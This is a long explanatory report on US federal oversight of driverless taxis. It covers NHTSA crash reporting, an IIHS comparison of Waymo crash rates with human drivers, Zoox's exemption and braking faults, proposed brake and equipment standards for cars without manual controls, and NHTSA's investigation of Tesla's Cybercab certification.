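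NHTSA learns of most robotaxi crashes from reports that companies must file under its Standing General Order 2021-01. Before 2021, it relied on news stories, police referrals and voluntary reports from companies. The order is an enforcement tool meant to help the agency learn of crashes quickly, spot trends and open investigations. NHTSA's investigation into Zoox's braking began with a review of these reports.

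In April 2025, NHTSA reduced its crash-reporting requirements, effective 16 June. It dropped some types of crash that had rarely led to follow-up, or in which the automated system was unlikely to have played a meaningful part. It also stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash, stopped requiring monthly reports from companies with no crashes, and changed some deadlines. Companies must still report most of the crashes they had to report before.

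The old rules counted some very minor events. A vehicle that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot had to be reported as a crash, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's summary of its study. Dropping trivial reports makes sense for an agency looking for defects, but it makes crash totals from before and after June 2025 harder to compare.

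From June to the end of 2025, companies reported 517 crashes involving automated driving systems. By July 2026, NHTSA's follow-up under the revised order had contributed to seven investigations and prompted seven recalls, counts that include driver-assistance systems in ordinary cars.

IIHS researchers examined the reports from 2021 to 2024 and found 736 crashes on public roads with the automated system switched on. They judged 22 percent of these serious enough that a person would probably have reported them to the police. Of those serious crashes, 89 involved Waymo vehicles, 50 involved Cruise vehicles and 10 involved Zoox vehicles.

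Judging whether ten crashes is many or few requires knowing how far Zoox's vehicles drove. The rate would be 10 such crashes per million miles if they drove 1 million miles in those years, but only one per million if they drove 10 million. The order requires companies to report crashes, but not miles or whether a human was supervising, so readers cannot use the reports to distinguish a safe company from one that hardly drives. The reports also cover a period before Zoox offered rides to the public. Even with the right mileage, the ten crashes would mostly involve older software, much of it running with a safety driver.

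### The evidence for Waymo

Waymo does publish its driverless mileage, which let IIHS compare its vehicles with human drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) uses the federal crash reports, excluding hundreds of duplicates and any report in which the automation was off, the vehicle was not on a public road or no real crash had occurred.

The harder problem was that robotaxi companies report nearly every crash, while people leave about half of theirs unreported. The researchers therefore read the description of each robotaxi crash and decided whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted any crash in which an airbag went off, for example, but generally not one in which somebody complained of pain and then left. They compared the crashes they counted with those that human drivers had in the same areas and years and that were reported to the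 police.

Waymo's vehicles had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers covered about 222 billion miles in the comparison.

| Crashes per mile | Waymo compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 68% lower |
| Crashes with injuries | 81% lower |
| Single-vehicle crashes | 85% lower |
| Waymo hits another vehicle from behind | 91% lower |
| Another vehicle hits Waymo from behind | 40% lower |
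| Phoenix | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin (small sample) | 4% higher |

This is good evidence from an organization independent of Waymo. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) ranked it among the strongest evidence yet that driverless vehicles can outperform people. The method may understate Waymo's advantage, because many human drivers don't report crashes that a reasonable person would. However, the researchers had to judge each crash from Waymo's own description, and the figures for each city are uncertain because there were only 64 crashes across all four. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggested that the weaker San Francisco result might partly reflect inconsistency in what counts as reportable to the police.

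The result does not transfer to Zoox, which has different software, a different vehicle and much less experience. Teoh and colleagues limited their findings to the driverless vehicles they studied. Even Waymo's advantage was about half as large in San Francisco as in Phoenix, so a good record in one city is only a rough guide to the next. The study did not include Las Vegas, where Zoox charges fares. Rear-end crashes show why the software matters. Other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind less often than they hit human-driven cars, while unnecessary braking by Zoox's test cars contributed to crashes of this kind.

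The main figures Zoox has published are the 3 million miles it had driven by the time it began charging fares in August 2026 and its total of roughly one million riders. Neither figure measures how well its vehicles drive.

Zoox's 3 million miles would be enough for a rough comparison with Waymo and human drivers if the company released more data. Waymo had 64 crashes in 50 million miles, or about 1.3 per million, which implies a human rate of about 4 per million. Over 3 million miles, Zoox would have had about 12 police-reportable crashes at the human rate and about 4 at Waymo's. A total near either number would be informative, although chance could easily shift it by several crashes. Zoox would also have to say which miles were driverless and, because human crash rates vary by city, where they were driven.

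### Whether reporting and enforcement are enough

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a group that campaigns for stricter vehicle safety rules, objected that Zoox had not supplied detailed evidence that its vehicles could operate safely on public roads. Its general counsel, Peter Kurdock, told Funk that the company had offered "lots of promises" and "glossy language" without data to support them. Cathy Chase, the group's president, complained more broadly that automated vehicles were being deployed on a mass scale before the evidence justified it.

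Chase's claim is too broad for the industry, because IIHS had published its Waymo results a week before NHTSA announced the Zoox exemption. She is close to right about Zoox, at least on the public evidence. The company gave NHTSA extensive technical material but claimed confidentiality for parts of it, so no one outside the agency, including Kurdock, can check how much those parts prove.

When NHTSA announced the exemption, Morrison promised "strong enforcement oversight" of the vehicles while the agency creates "performance requirements" for their driving. He told Reuters, in an interview published by Carrier Management, that the agency would "not hesitate" to use its full enforcement powers if problems continued. The exemption requires monthly reports, which should help the agency spot them.

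Zoox's record partly supports this answer. After the crashes of April and May 2025, the company stopped its driverless vehicles, found the fault and installed new software within two weeks. But the lane-crossing problem lasted almost four months. The robotaxis got the final braking update more than six months after the crashes that revealed the fault, although Zoox says it took interim measures within a day of each crash.

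This kind of supervision also starts only after something has gone wrong. That does little harm with 105 vehicles on the road. If the fleet grew to the 5,000 vehicles that the exemption allows, and each drove as much as now, a rare fault would occur almost 48 times as often until someone repaired it. NHTSA can stop the fleet or refuse to let it expand, but it would need to recognize a worsening trend in time.

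Current crash reports are poorly suited to monitoring safety after deployment. IIHS president David Harkey was encouraged by Waymo's results but said the current way of collecting data "isn't good enough" to monitor fleets as they grow much larger. Teoh and colleagues called their own method of reading each crash description unsustainable as the number of crashes grows. This is a more serious problem for NHTSA than Chase's criticism, because the agency can justify allowing deployment first only if it can see what happens afterwards.

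Requiring companies to report their mileage would fix much of this at little cost. NHTSA required Nuro to report mileage every 90 days under its 2020 exemption, but Baker Donelson's summary of Zoox's conditions does not mention mileage. The agency is drafting a regulation to make the crash-reporting order permanent. If that regulation also required companies to report driverless miles by city, researchers could calculate a crash rate for every robotaxi company, including those that need no exemption.

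## The proposed rules for cars without brake pedals or other manual controls

On 26 June 2026, five weeks before Zoox's exemption took effect, NHTSA proposed to drop the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that only software can drive. The agency has proposed or planned similar changes to ten other standards. Once these changes are final, a company could itself certify many cars without manual controls, as it does ordinary cars. Those cars would not be subject to the limit of 2,500 a year or the conditions NHTSA attaches to exemptions.

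### Vehicles and controls covered by the brake proposal

The proposal covers light vehicles that have an automated driving system but no "manually operated driving controls". In the Federal Register text of a related proposal, NHTSA defines these as controls that an occupant can reach and use to steer or change speed continuously and in real time. They count even when nobody is using them, so a converted robotaxi would keep its brake pedal even if no one ever sits behind the wheel. A button used only to request that the car pull over would probably not count.

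Under the proposed rules, NHTSA would stop requiring the vehicles covered to have a foot control for the main brakes and a hand or foot control for the parking brake. Onboard systems would have to apply both brakes. This would exclude a car that can brake only on a signal from outside, which would be unable to brake whenever it lost its data link. Zoox's remote assistants could still tell a vehicle to stop, as long as the vehicle can also brake by itself.

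NHTSA also has a safety reason for removing the pedal. A passenger could press a pedal by accident and override the driving system, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). No federal standard requires an accelerator, as the agency confirmed to Cannon (2026) in *DOT ready to put the brakes on brake pedal requirement*, so removing it does not raise the same legal problem.

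NHTSA wrote in its summary of the proposal that the change would remove "unnecessary regulatory burdens and costs without detriment to vehicle safety", but gave no dollar figure there. A brake pedal is cheap, so most of the savings would probably come from avoiding the exemption process, which took Zoox eleven months.

### Testing the brakes without a foot

NHTSA has been considering for years how to test cars without manual controls. In a May 2019 notice, it used the brake standard as its first example of a rule that requires a manual control (NHTSA, 2019). The notice listed several ways to run a test written for a human driver. Engineers could let the car drive itself normally, have it follow a pre-programmed routine, operate it with an external controller, or simulate the test.

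The existing test limits how hard the driver may press the brake pedal. A car without a pedal instead has an actuator, which turns an electronic command into mechanical force on the brakes. NHTSA's 2026 proposal would let the manufacturer specify the braking command. Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that NHTSA would measure stopping distance from when the system transmits the command, rather than from when a foot applies force.

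Measuring stopping distance from the braking command makes the test stricter than measuring from the moment the actuator moves, because it includes delays in the car's own electronics. At 100 km/h a car travels 2.8 meters in a tenth of a second, so any delay between the command and the brakes taking hold uses up part of the permitted distance.

The maximum stopping distances would not change. A car with cool brakes would still have to stop from 100 km/h within 70 meters. With hot brakes, it would have to stop from that speed within 89 meters in at least one of two consecutive stops. Ganesh Shete, a vehicle compliance specialist who described these limits in Automotive Testing Technology International, added that the wheels still could not lock for more than a tenth of a second above 15 km/h.

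Shete identified two problems that the proposal leaves open. First, the industry has not agreed on which electronic signal is equivalent to a driver stamping on the brake pedal. It might be a target rate of deceleration, a requested torque or an actuator position. Second, independent laboratories would need the manufacturer's confidential signal data to send the right command.

A manufacturer has no reason to choose a weak braking command for the test, because a longer stop could fail. But it could choose a stronger command than its driving software ever sends in traffic. The car would then pass with a shorter stop than any passenger would get in an emergency. NHTSA could prevent this by requiring evidence that the software uses the same maximum command on the road.

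The other problem is heat. Brakes grip less well when hot, so a driver has to press harder to slow the car at the same rate. An automated system can make that adjustment itself. If it used 60 percent of the available pressure when the brakes were cool and 90 percent when they were hot, the stopping distance might be the same even though most of the reserve was gone. Engineers could test with the adjustment off to measure the hardware, or with it on because passengers will ride that way. Testing both ways would give the most information but take longer.

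The proposal would change the parking brake requirements for all light vehicles, including those with human drivers. NHTSA would no longer require the brake to work by friction, so a manufacturer could use a mechanical lock in the drivetrain. The brake would still have to pass the existing slope test while staying engaged without electric power.

### Warning lights and requests to stop

The brake warning light must currently be visible to the driver. In a car without a driver, NHTSA wants every passenger to be able to see the light from their seat, so they can make an informed decision about using the vehicle. The agency also asked whether a message in an app or an alert in the cabin would work better. A message before pickup would be more useful than a light because it would reach people before they got in, but it would be better still for the company to take the car out of service. NHTSA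 would no longer require the light to come on when the parking brake is applied, because the driving system already monitors that brake.

NHTSA did not decide how passengers should stop the car. A passenger who feels ill may want to get out at once, but stopping in a fast lane could cause a crash. A stop button would therefore have to work partly as a request, with the software choosing a safe place to stop. According to Sidley, NHTSA plans to address this through its powers over safety defects for now, and through standards for automated driving later.

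### Comments on the brake proposal

NHTSA extended the comment period from 27 July to 26 August 2026 at the request of the law firm Varnum. On the last day, the Transportation Trades Department, a union federation that had also opposed Zoox's exemption, urged the agency to withdraw the proposal in *Modernization of FMVSS No. 135 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026). The federation wanted enforceable safety standards for automated vehicles before companies put them on the road. It said NHTSA should not "passively monitor" the technology and adjust old rules to accommodate it.

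The federation's main evidence was a July 2026 letter from NHTSA about robotaxis that interfered with police and firefighters. The letter shows why standards for driving are needed, but it is weak evidence for keeping the brake pedal. Most robotaxis on US roads are converted cars that already have a brake pedal, and the pedal does not help when the software drives past traffic cones with nobody in the driver's seat.

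State officials asked NHTSA to delay the change. In *Modernization of FMVSS No. 135 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026), the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA) argued that first responders need manual controls to handle a vehicle in an emergency. It also wanted NHTSA to settle how a passenger's stop control would interact with the automated brakes, and to require suitable driving credentials for anyone who operates a vehicle remotely.

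The association has a good point about emergencies, but a brake pedal alone would not solve the problem. Firefighters who find a robotaxi blocking their station need to release its parking brake, steer it and move it, and a pedal would let them do none of this in a car without a steering wheel. A standard procedure for emergency crews to disable and move any driverless vehicle would help more. The association has a stronger case for rules on passenger stop controls, because without them companies could give similar buttons quite different effects.

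NHTSA does not appear to have issued a final brake rule by early December 2026. Until it does, a manufacturer that leaves out the pedal must comply with the existing standard or obtain an exemption.

### The other standards and Zoox's exemption

NHTSA has published proposals for five standards, including the one for brakes. In its July 2026 announcement, the agency named six more that it intends to change. The table shows which of these standards matter to Zoox and also includes the standard on glass, which was not on that list.

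| Standard | Planned change for vehicles without manual controls | Stage by August 2026 | Part of Zoox's exemption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 101, controls and displays | Update to account for automated vehicles | Planned | No |
| No. 102, gear selection | No display of the selected gear | Proposed 16 March | No |
| Nos. 103 and 104, windshields | Neither standard would apply | Proposed 16 March | Yes |
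| No. 108, lamps | Update to account for automated vehicles | Planned | Yes |
| No. 110, tires | Tire placard on the left if the car has no "driver's side" | Proposed 1 April | No |
| No. 111, rear visibility | Requirements for detecting test objects | Planned | Yes |
| No. 126, stability control | Changes for cars without a steering wheel | Planned | No |
| No. 135, brakes | No manual brake controls | Proposed 26 June | Yes |
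| Nos. 201 and 208, occupant protection | Changes to rules on sun visors and warning labels | Planned | Yes |
| No. 205, glass | Revision apparently not specific to automated vehicles | Under revision | Yes |

Some of these changes are very small, such as the tire proposal, which concerns one section of a standard on where to put a label. NHTSA accepted comments on it until 1 May, according to National Law Review's *NHTSA’s Commitment to a Federal AV Standard* (2026). The windshield proposal is much broader. Two whole standards would no longer apply to vehicles without manual controls. NHTSA argued that defoggers and wipers help a driver see and do not meet the same safety need in these vehicles. Manufacturers could still install them.

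The change to No. 111 may be more demanding. According to Sidley's *The Department of Transportation’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026), NHTSA plans "functional requirements" for detecting the cylinders that testers place behind a car. The existing camera test checks whether a driver could see these objects on a screen. If the new test checks whether the vehicle itself detects them, it would still cover only a small part of driving, since a car can detect an object and then respond badly.

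Zoox would still need an exemption even if NHTSA adopted every proposal it has published so far, because those proposals cover only three of the eight standards in Zoox's exemption (defogging, wiping and brakes). Zoox would also need the planned changes on lamps, rear visibility, sun visors and warning labels, and the standard on glass would still be an obstacle after that.

Sidley found that NHTSA was revising all eight standards, seven of them in rulemakings specifically about automated vehicles. The eighth is evidently No. 205, on glass, and a general revision may or may not allow the type that Zoox uses. A vehicle that fails even one standard needs an exemption and counts toward the annual limit. If the new rule does not allow Zoox's glass, the company would probably do better to change the windshield than to keep production under the limit.

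NHTSA expects that individual exemptions "may no longer be necessary" once it finishes its rule changes. A different design could stop needing an exemption before Zoox's does, and Transport Topics reported that the brake proposal could help Tesla's Cybercab.

New rules would not necessarily release the robotaxis Zoox has already built from the terms of its exemption. NHTSA proposed that the windshield changes apply to vehicles manufactured at least 180 days after it publishes the final rule. If it does the same for the other standards, Zoox could have nearly identical robotaxis operating under different rules in Las Vegas. The older ones would presumably remain subject to the exemption and its Operational Authorization, while newer ones that met the revised standards would not. Zoox might ask NHTSA to end that difference, or keep the whole fleet under one set of operating rules for convenience.

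### From equipment rules to driving standards

None of these changes would test whether the software drives well. Sidley noted that NHTSA acknowledged the brake proposal does not address whether a car brakes when traffic requires it. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* distinguishes a vehicle's ability to stop when commanded from its performance in real traffic, for which the agency is developing other requirements.

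Updating an old rule mostly means adapting it to cars without manual controls. For example, NHTSA already limits stopping distance and needs only a new way to apply the brakes in the test. The agency has spent years researching what it calls "safety-neutral technical translations" of its standards, and released the fourth and last volume of that research in December 2025. The volume covers 23 standards, including ones on seating and heavy vehicles that Zoox's exemption does not cover.

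NHTSA has no existing limit to adapt for a driving standard. It first has to decide what a competent system must do, then find a test that produces the same result each time. For example, it could send a dummy cyclist across the road at a set speed and check whether the car stops. The test would be objective, but a developer could tune its software to pass, and the software might still have trouble with a cyclist who wobbles or carries a large box. Varying the scenario would make this tuning harder, but companies certify their own vehicles, so they must be able to tell in advance whether those vehicles comply.

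NHTSA announced on 10 March 2026 that it had begun work on performance requirements. The Department of Transportation said in the regulatory agenda it released in July that the work would identify "behavioral competencies", or driving skills, and ways to test them. It would also develop measures to predict and track safety results for each skill. Tracking results matters because closed-course tests can't include every situation a robotaxi will meet on the street.

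On 24 June, the United States also voted with China, Japan and Europe for a United Nations regulation on automated driving systems, according to NHTSA. The draft NHTSA circulated in January required a safety case, a safety management system and monitoring after deployment. NHTSA would still have to make its own rules before any of this became a federal safety standard. A safety case is difficult to fit into the American system because the Safety Act requires standards in objective terms, and two competent reviewers can disagree about whether a written argument is convincing.

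### A2SCEND, new guidance and the timetable

A2SCEND is NHTSA's three-year, $5 million project with SAE Industry Technologies Consortia. The agency wants the results to inform a single national standard in place of differing state requirements. The budget, about $1.7 million a year, is modest for that purpose, so the project will probably depend heavily on data and staff from the companies NHTSA intends to regulate. Those companies know the most about the technology, but they also have an interest in tests their own systems can pass.

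NHTSA is also updating its technical guidance for automated vehicles for the first time since 2017. It plans to cover safety management, remote assistance, behavior after a crash and encounters with emergency crews, and has opened a docket for public suggestions. Its July announcement did not include a publication date. The guidance will not be binding, but Sidley expects it to indicate what the agency considers an unreasonable safety risk, which could influence investigations and recalls. A company that ignored clear advice on smoke or flashing lights would find it harder to argue later that the problem was unforeseeable.

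The timetable for binding standards is much less certain. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, expects the first ones by the end of the Trump administration, in January 2029. But in July 2026 the work was still at the "pre-rule" stage, which comes before a formal proposal, and Sidley doubted that the agency would finish in time. If A2SCEND runs for three years from its announcement, it will end in mid-2029, six months after Morrison's target, although NHTSA could use early results. The changes to equipment rules are much closer to completion, so they will probably take effect first.

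### Whether to remove the old rules first

The case for removing the old rules first is that many of them do no good in a car without a driver. NHTSA has argued that detailed standards written for the technology of the 1970s or 1980s can hold back newer designs. A pedal requirement does not keep bad driving software off the road, so keeping it until a driving test is ready would be a poor way to protect the public. The brake proposal also keeps the required stopping distances, the part of the standard that prevents crashes.

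Removing rules may help NHTSA add new ones. A Trump administration executive order requires agencies to identify at least ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they propose a new one, and to offset the new regulation's cost. Sidley noted that the department classes these changes as deregulatory, so they might count toward the ten repeals.

The risk in this order is that the conditions attached to exemptions would disappear too. Zoox must report monthly, stay within mapped areas and keep its vehicles off the road in adverse weather because it needs an exemption. If a later model met the revised standards, NHTSA could no longer impose those terms through an exemption. The clearest example is the windshield proposal, which would remove the wiper requirement without adding one for cleaning sensors. The weather restriction, which now partly makes up for missing wipers, would no longer apply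 to that model.

On the day it published the brake proposal, NHTSA also gave up one possible replacement by formally withdrawing AV STEP, a voluntary program under which independent assessors would have examined companies' safety cases. The agency concluded that few companies would join. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation had warned that the reporting burden would probably outweigh the benefits for most applicants, while the National Safety Council wanted the program to be mandatory, according to Crowell. The low expected participation was a good reason to change the program, but NHTSA could equally have responded by making part of it mandatory.

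NHTSA would keep its defect powers, and its crash-reporting order would still apply. States could impose their own limits unless Congress overrode them. The same protections now apply to converted robotaxis, so purpose-built cars would not be treated more leniently. The rules would achieve this equal treatment by reducing supervision of Zoox to the level its competitors already have.

On balance, NHTSA is right to remove the pedal requirement before it has a full driving test, because having a pedal doesn't show how well a car drives itself and the test may be years away. But the agency should not let the exemption conditions lapse without a substitute. It is already drafting a permanent crash-reporting rule, which it could use to require mileage and monthly safety reports from every driverless service, whether or not the cars have pedals. This reporting requirement would not satisfy the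 Transportation Trades Department, which wants companies to pass a test before deployment, but NHTSA could introduce it much sooner than it could write the test.

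## Why Zoox came before Waymo and Tesla

Zoox was the first company to charge fares in a US passenger vehicle built without manual controls. Alphabet's Waymo charged for driverless rides earlier, but in cars that still had steering wheels. It opened its driverless service to the public in the Phoenix area in October 2020. Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, but it entered commercial service on 3 September 2026, 24 days after Zoox sold its first ride.

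Claims Journal called Zoox's fares the first in the US for taxis without manual controls, and no rival seems to have charged them earlier. Cruise never got permission to run the Origin commercially, and Nuro's exempted vehicle carried groceries. The most likely exception would be an imported vehicle with a demonstration exemption, but no report has emerged of one selling rides before August 2026.

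Zoox was also the first company to receive a commercial exemption for a passenger vehicle without manual controls. It would still hold that record if Tesla had launched a month earlier and beaten it to charging fares, because Tesla never asked for an exemption.

### Waymo's converted cars

Waymo buys vehicles from carmakers and fits them with its own sensors and computers. Its fleet has long relied on modified Jaguar I-Pace electric cars. In August 2026 it also opened rides in a newer van, the Ojai, to all its customers in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*). Transport Topics noted that Zoox's design requires federal approval that Waymo's current fleet does not.

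This left Waymo free to grow as fast as its money, software and the states allowed. It had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026, almost 40 times as many as Zoox had in July. Waymo wants 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to a report by the news site Semafor, cited in Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. That would add 12,000 cars in 2027 alone, nearly five times as many as Zoox's exemption allows in a year.

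In early September, Waymo opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) put the new total at 14 cities, while *4 Million Trips Per Month* (Herger, 2026) counted 13 metropolitan areas. The totals may differ only because the two sources separate neighboring cities differently.

The best ride figures come from California, where companies have to report them. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). That one-month total for one state exceeds the roughly one million riders Zoox has carried in all its cities since September 2025. National figures are much less certain. The title of Herger's post suggests, with a question mark, 4 million trips a month, or a little over 900,000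 a week.

Waymo still answers to regulators even though its cars have steering wheels. InsideEVs reported by early December that the company had taken its robotaxis off all US highways after a ban in California. But that dispute was about driving, and Waymo could keep running the same cars on other streets. If NHTSA found that a vehicle's design violated a federal standard, the finding would affect the car on every street in the country.

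Waymo does not appear to have applied for an exemption for a vehicle without manual controls, and it has little reason to hurry. A driver's seat, wheel and pedals take up room in a driverless taxi, but losing that room has so far hurt Waymo's business much less than waiting for an exemption would have. If NHTSA finishes rewriting its standards, Waymo could order vehicles without controls and put them straight into a service that already has customers.

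### Tesla's Cybercab

Tesla's Cybercab is a two-seat car with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. The company's robotaxi service had relied on Model Ys, which have the usual controls, so Tesla had started out much as Waymo did.

Tesla was slow to explain publicly how the Cybercab would meet federal law. In April 2026, the fan site Tesla North reported in *Tesla Found a Way to Mass Produce Its Robotaxi* that the company would certify the car itself instead of seeking an exemption. It said Tesla had designed the car to comply with "updated" standards that allow for such vehicles. NHTSA had updated its occupant protection rules in 2022 but had not yet proposed its change to the brake standard. In late July, Tesla was already building the car but had still "not outlined its path for regulatory approvals", according to Carrier Management.

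When Tesla launched the Cybercab in Austin, Texas, it told NHTSA that it had certified the vehicles there as meeting every applicable standard and planned to add vehicles and locations gradually. NHTSA opened an investigation, AQ26002, the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the investigation covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles, although only a small number were in service at first. The agency wants to know how much Tesla's certification depended on deciding that some standards do not apply to the Cybercab.

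On an earnings call before the launch, Tesla's engineering chief, Lars Moravy, said the company had been "open and honest" with NHTSA for years about its plans. He stopped short of saying the two were "in lockstep", but said "I feel like we have a partner there", as Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) reported. When NHTSA announced the investigation, it said it hoped to finish rewriting its standards in the coming months, but that "existing standards remain in force" until then.

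On 10 September the agency sent Tesla a special order with 21 requests to answer under oath. Failing to answer fully and truthfully could cost the company up to $139 million (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*). Peter Simshauser, who signed the order as chief counsel, had also signed the 2025 letter that opened demonstration exemptions to American-built vehicles.

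Several of the requests concern equipment that Zoox's vehicle also lacks. NHTSA asked about mirrors, turn signals that cancel when the steering wheel turns back, and the rule that "the service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control". Rivers (2026) reported in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* that NHTSA also asked whether Tesla had used temporary controls to certify the car.

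That last question may indicate Tesla's defense. When NHTSA opened the investigation, it described the Cybercabs as lacking "permanently attached" manual controls, an odd phrase unless some other kind of control exists. A company might argue that a car with a detachable pedal met the brake standard when it was certified. But Rivers pointed out that other rules forbid manufacturers from disabling required safety equipment. General Motors had also planned to use cars with manual controls for testing, but it asked for an exemption for the cars without them.

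Tesla asked for eight more weeks to reply, and NHTSA moved the deadline from 30 September to 30 October. The public version of Tesla's reply is a single sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information." Nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can therefore say with confidence what the company's legal theory is. Zoox's 2022 reply had long redactions but did set out its legal theory.

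News coverage up to early December 2026 does not appear to report a finding for or against Tesla, or an application for an exemption. The Cybercab is now available in Dallas, according to InsideEVs. In October, EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026) reported that Tesla aimed to deliver the first cars to customers by the end of the year. Zoox may not sell its vehicles to the public.

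### Whether the Zoox decision helps Tesla

Five weeks before the Cybercab launch, Axios argued that Zoox's exemption also helped Tesla, because NHTSA said in the grant that it has no performance requirements for driving software. Tesla's driving system has drawn heavy scrutiny for relying on cameras alone. Former Cruise executive Rob Grant told Axios that NHTSA's statement "removes any question" of how well Tesla's system performs, and so helps the company certify itself.

 

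Grant overstates the effect. The legal obstacle to certifying the Cybercab was its missing equipment, and the Zoox decision did not remove the requirements for that equipment. The quality of Tesla's cameras was not a legal obstacle, because the standards had never covered driving skill.

The decision weakens one argument Tesla might make, that rules written for human drivers do not apply to a car without one. NHTSA's *Notice of grant of application for temporary exemption* describes Zoox's vehicle as one that "does not comply with certain requirements" in eight standards. If such rules did not apply, Zoox would have had much less to be exempt from. Lambert expects Tesla to rely on roughly this argument, and NHTSA has asked Tesla in a special order which standards it considers inapplicable. Tesla can still argue that NHTSA misreads its own rules, since no court has decided the matter.

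Tesla also cannot rely on the finding that Zoox's vehicle is as safe overall as a compliant one. A company that certifies its own car has to meet each applicable standard, so a very short stopping distance does not make up for the lack of a required foot control.

Tesla's car may violate fewer standards than Zoox's did because its layout is closer to an ordinary car's. It might, for example, have the required type of windshield. But a single violation makes a certificate wrong, and the brake standard is the hardest for Tesla to get around.

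NHTSA also kept its power to act on bad driving. On 9 October it began evaluating a petition about alleged speeding by Tesla's robotaxis, both Model Ys and Cybercabs, in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists three videos as evidence and no crashes or injuries. The agency had not yet decided whether to investigate further, but a safety defect could lead to a recall whether or not the certification is valid.

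Zoox's experience with self-certification is both a warning and an encouragement to Tesla. Zoox spent 29 months under investigation, received a list of apparent violations and eventually applied for exemptions. But it kept its vehicles on the road throughout, and the dispute ended without a recall or a ruling that it had broken the law. A company that cares more about time than about its relations with the regulator might find that acceptable.

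The stakes are higher for Tesla, however. Zoox was giving free rides, mostly to employees and guests, and the investigation into it covered 64 vehicles when it closed. The Tesla investigation began with an estimated 1,000 vehicles, and the company is selling rides and wants to sell cars. NHTSA has also moved faster, opening an audit of Tesla's certification in less than a day, compared with eight months for Zoox.

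Tesla's best hope is probably that the rules change. Axios wrote that the company is betting that its reading of the current rules will survive or that the government will change them before the disagreement matters. New rules would help with future Cybercabs, but they would not automatically make the certificates for earlier ones true. If NHTSA applies the new brake standard only to vehicles built after the final rule, as it has proposed for windshields, the cars Tesla built in 2026 would still have to meet the old standard.

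NHTSA might see little point in recalling a car for lacking a pedal that newer cars don't need. Tesla's bet therefore depends at least as much on how the agency chooses to enforce the law as on what the law requires.

### Three strategies

| | Zoox | Waymo | Tesla's Cybercab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Four inward-facing seats, no manual controls | Converted cars and vans that keep their controls | Two seats, no manual controls |
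| Federal route | Commercial exemption | Certification | Certification, under investigation |
| Start of paid service | 10 August 2026 | Driverless rides open to the public in October 2020 | 3 September 2026 |
| Federal fleet limit | 2,500 new vehicles in any 12 months | None | None if the certification stands |
| Approximate fleet | 105 in July 2026 | 4,000 in October 2026 | 1,000 under investigation, fewer in service |
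| If NHTSA finishes its rule changes | Later vehicles might need no exemption | Could leave the controls out of later vehicles | Later cars could comply; earlier ones stay in doubt |
| If the rule changes stall | Must renew the exemption in 2028 | Can carry on as before | Must win the dispute, change the car or seek an exemption |

Waymo is least exposed to a rule change because it can use its current vehicles under either the old or the new standards. Zoox has a secure right to operate until July 2028, but NHTSA can tighten the terms by letter. Tesla has the most to gain or lose, depending on whether its approach works.

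The annual limit of 2,500 vehicles explains much of the difference between Zoox and Tesla. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wants to build millions of Cybercabs, and at that rate the first million would take 400 years. Zoox had 105 vehicles when it received its exemption, so the limit barely restricted it in the short run.

Tesla could still change course and seek an exemption, as Zoox did. NHTSA's July 2026 interim rule allows an exemption to cover vehicles built before it is granted, so the existing Cybercabs might qualify. But they could use up about 40 percent of a year's allowance, and NHTSA might well forbid sales to the public, as it did with Zoox. An exemption would therefore suit a small Tesla taxi service but not the business Musk has described.

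Reason magazine worried that Zoox, as the only holder of a commercial exemption for a robotaxi, would have an incumbent's advantages and could shape the rules for everyone. It cited NHTSA's plan for oversight that will "evolve as Zoox's technology advances", but that phrase describes the terms of Zoox's own exemption, and another company would get its own terms. Zoox is also an unlikely incumbent, because its fleet is a small fraction of the size of Waymo's and it has reporting duties its rivals don't share. Reason's concern would be stronger if NHTSA based its future driving standards mainly on data from Zoox, since the tests might then suit Zoox's system best.

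### What the dates can explain

The exemption determined when Zoox could start charging, since Nevada's permit alone would not have been enough. The reasons for its rivals' choices are harder to establish. Waymo's converted cars needed no exemption, but Waymo may have chosen them to avoid the cost of designing a vehicle and building a factory. The 2,500-vehicle limit is a very plausible reason for Tesla to avoid an exemption, and Axios presents it as one, but Tesla's full reasoning is unknown because its filing is confidential.

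The Zoox decision cannot have led Tesla to build a car without controls, because Tesla began production before NHTSA announced the decision. It might have encouraged Tesla to launch in September, but the timing alone is weak evidence, since Tesla may have been waiting until its cars and software were ready.

General Motors' experience suggests that Zoox would not have been first by a wider margin if it had applied for a commercial exemption in 2022 instead of certifying its own vehicle. GM applied for an exemption for the Origin that February and never got a decision. By the time Zoox applied, NHTSA had promised faster decisions and already knew Zoox's vehicle.
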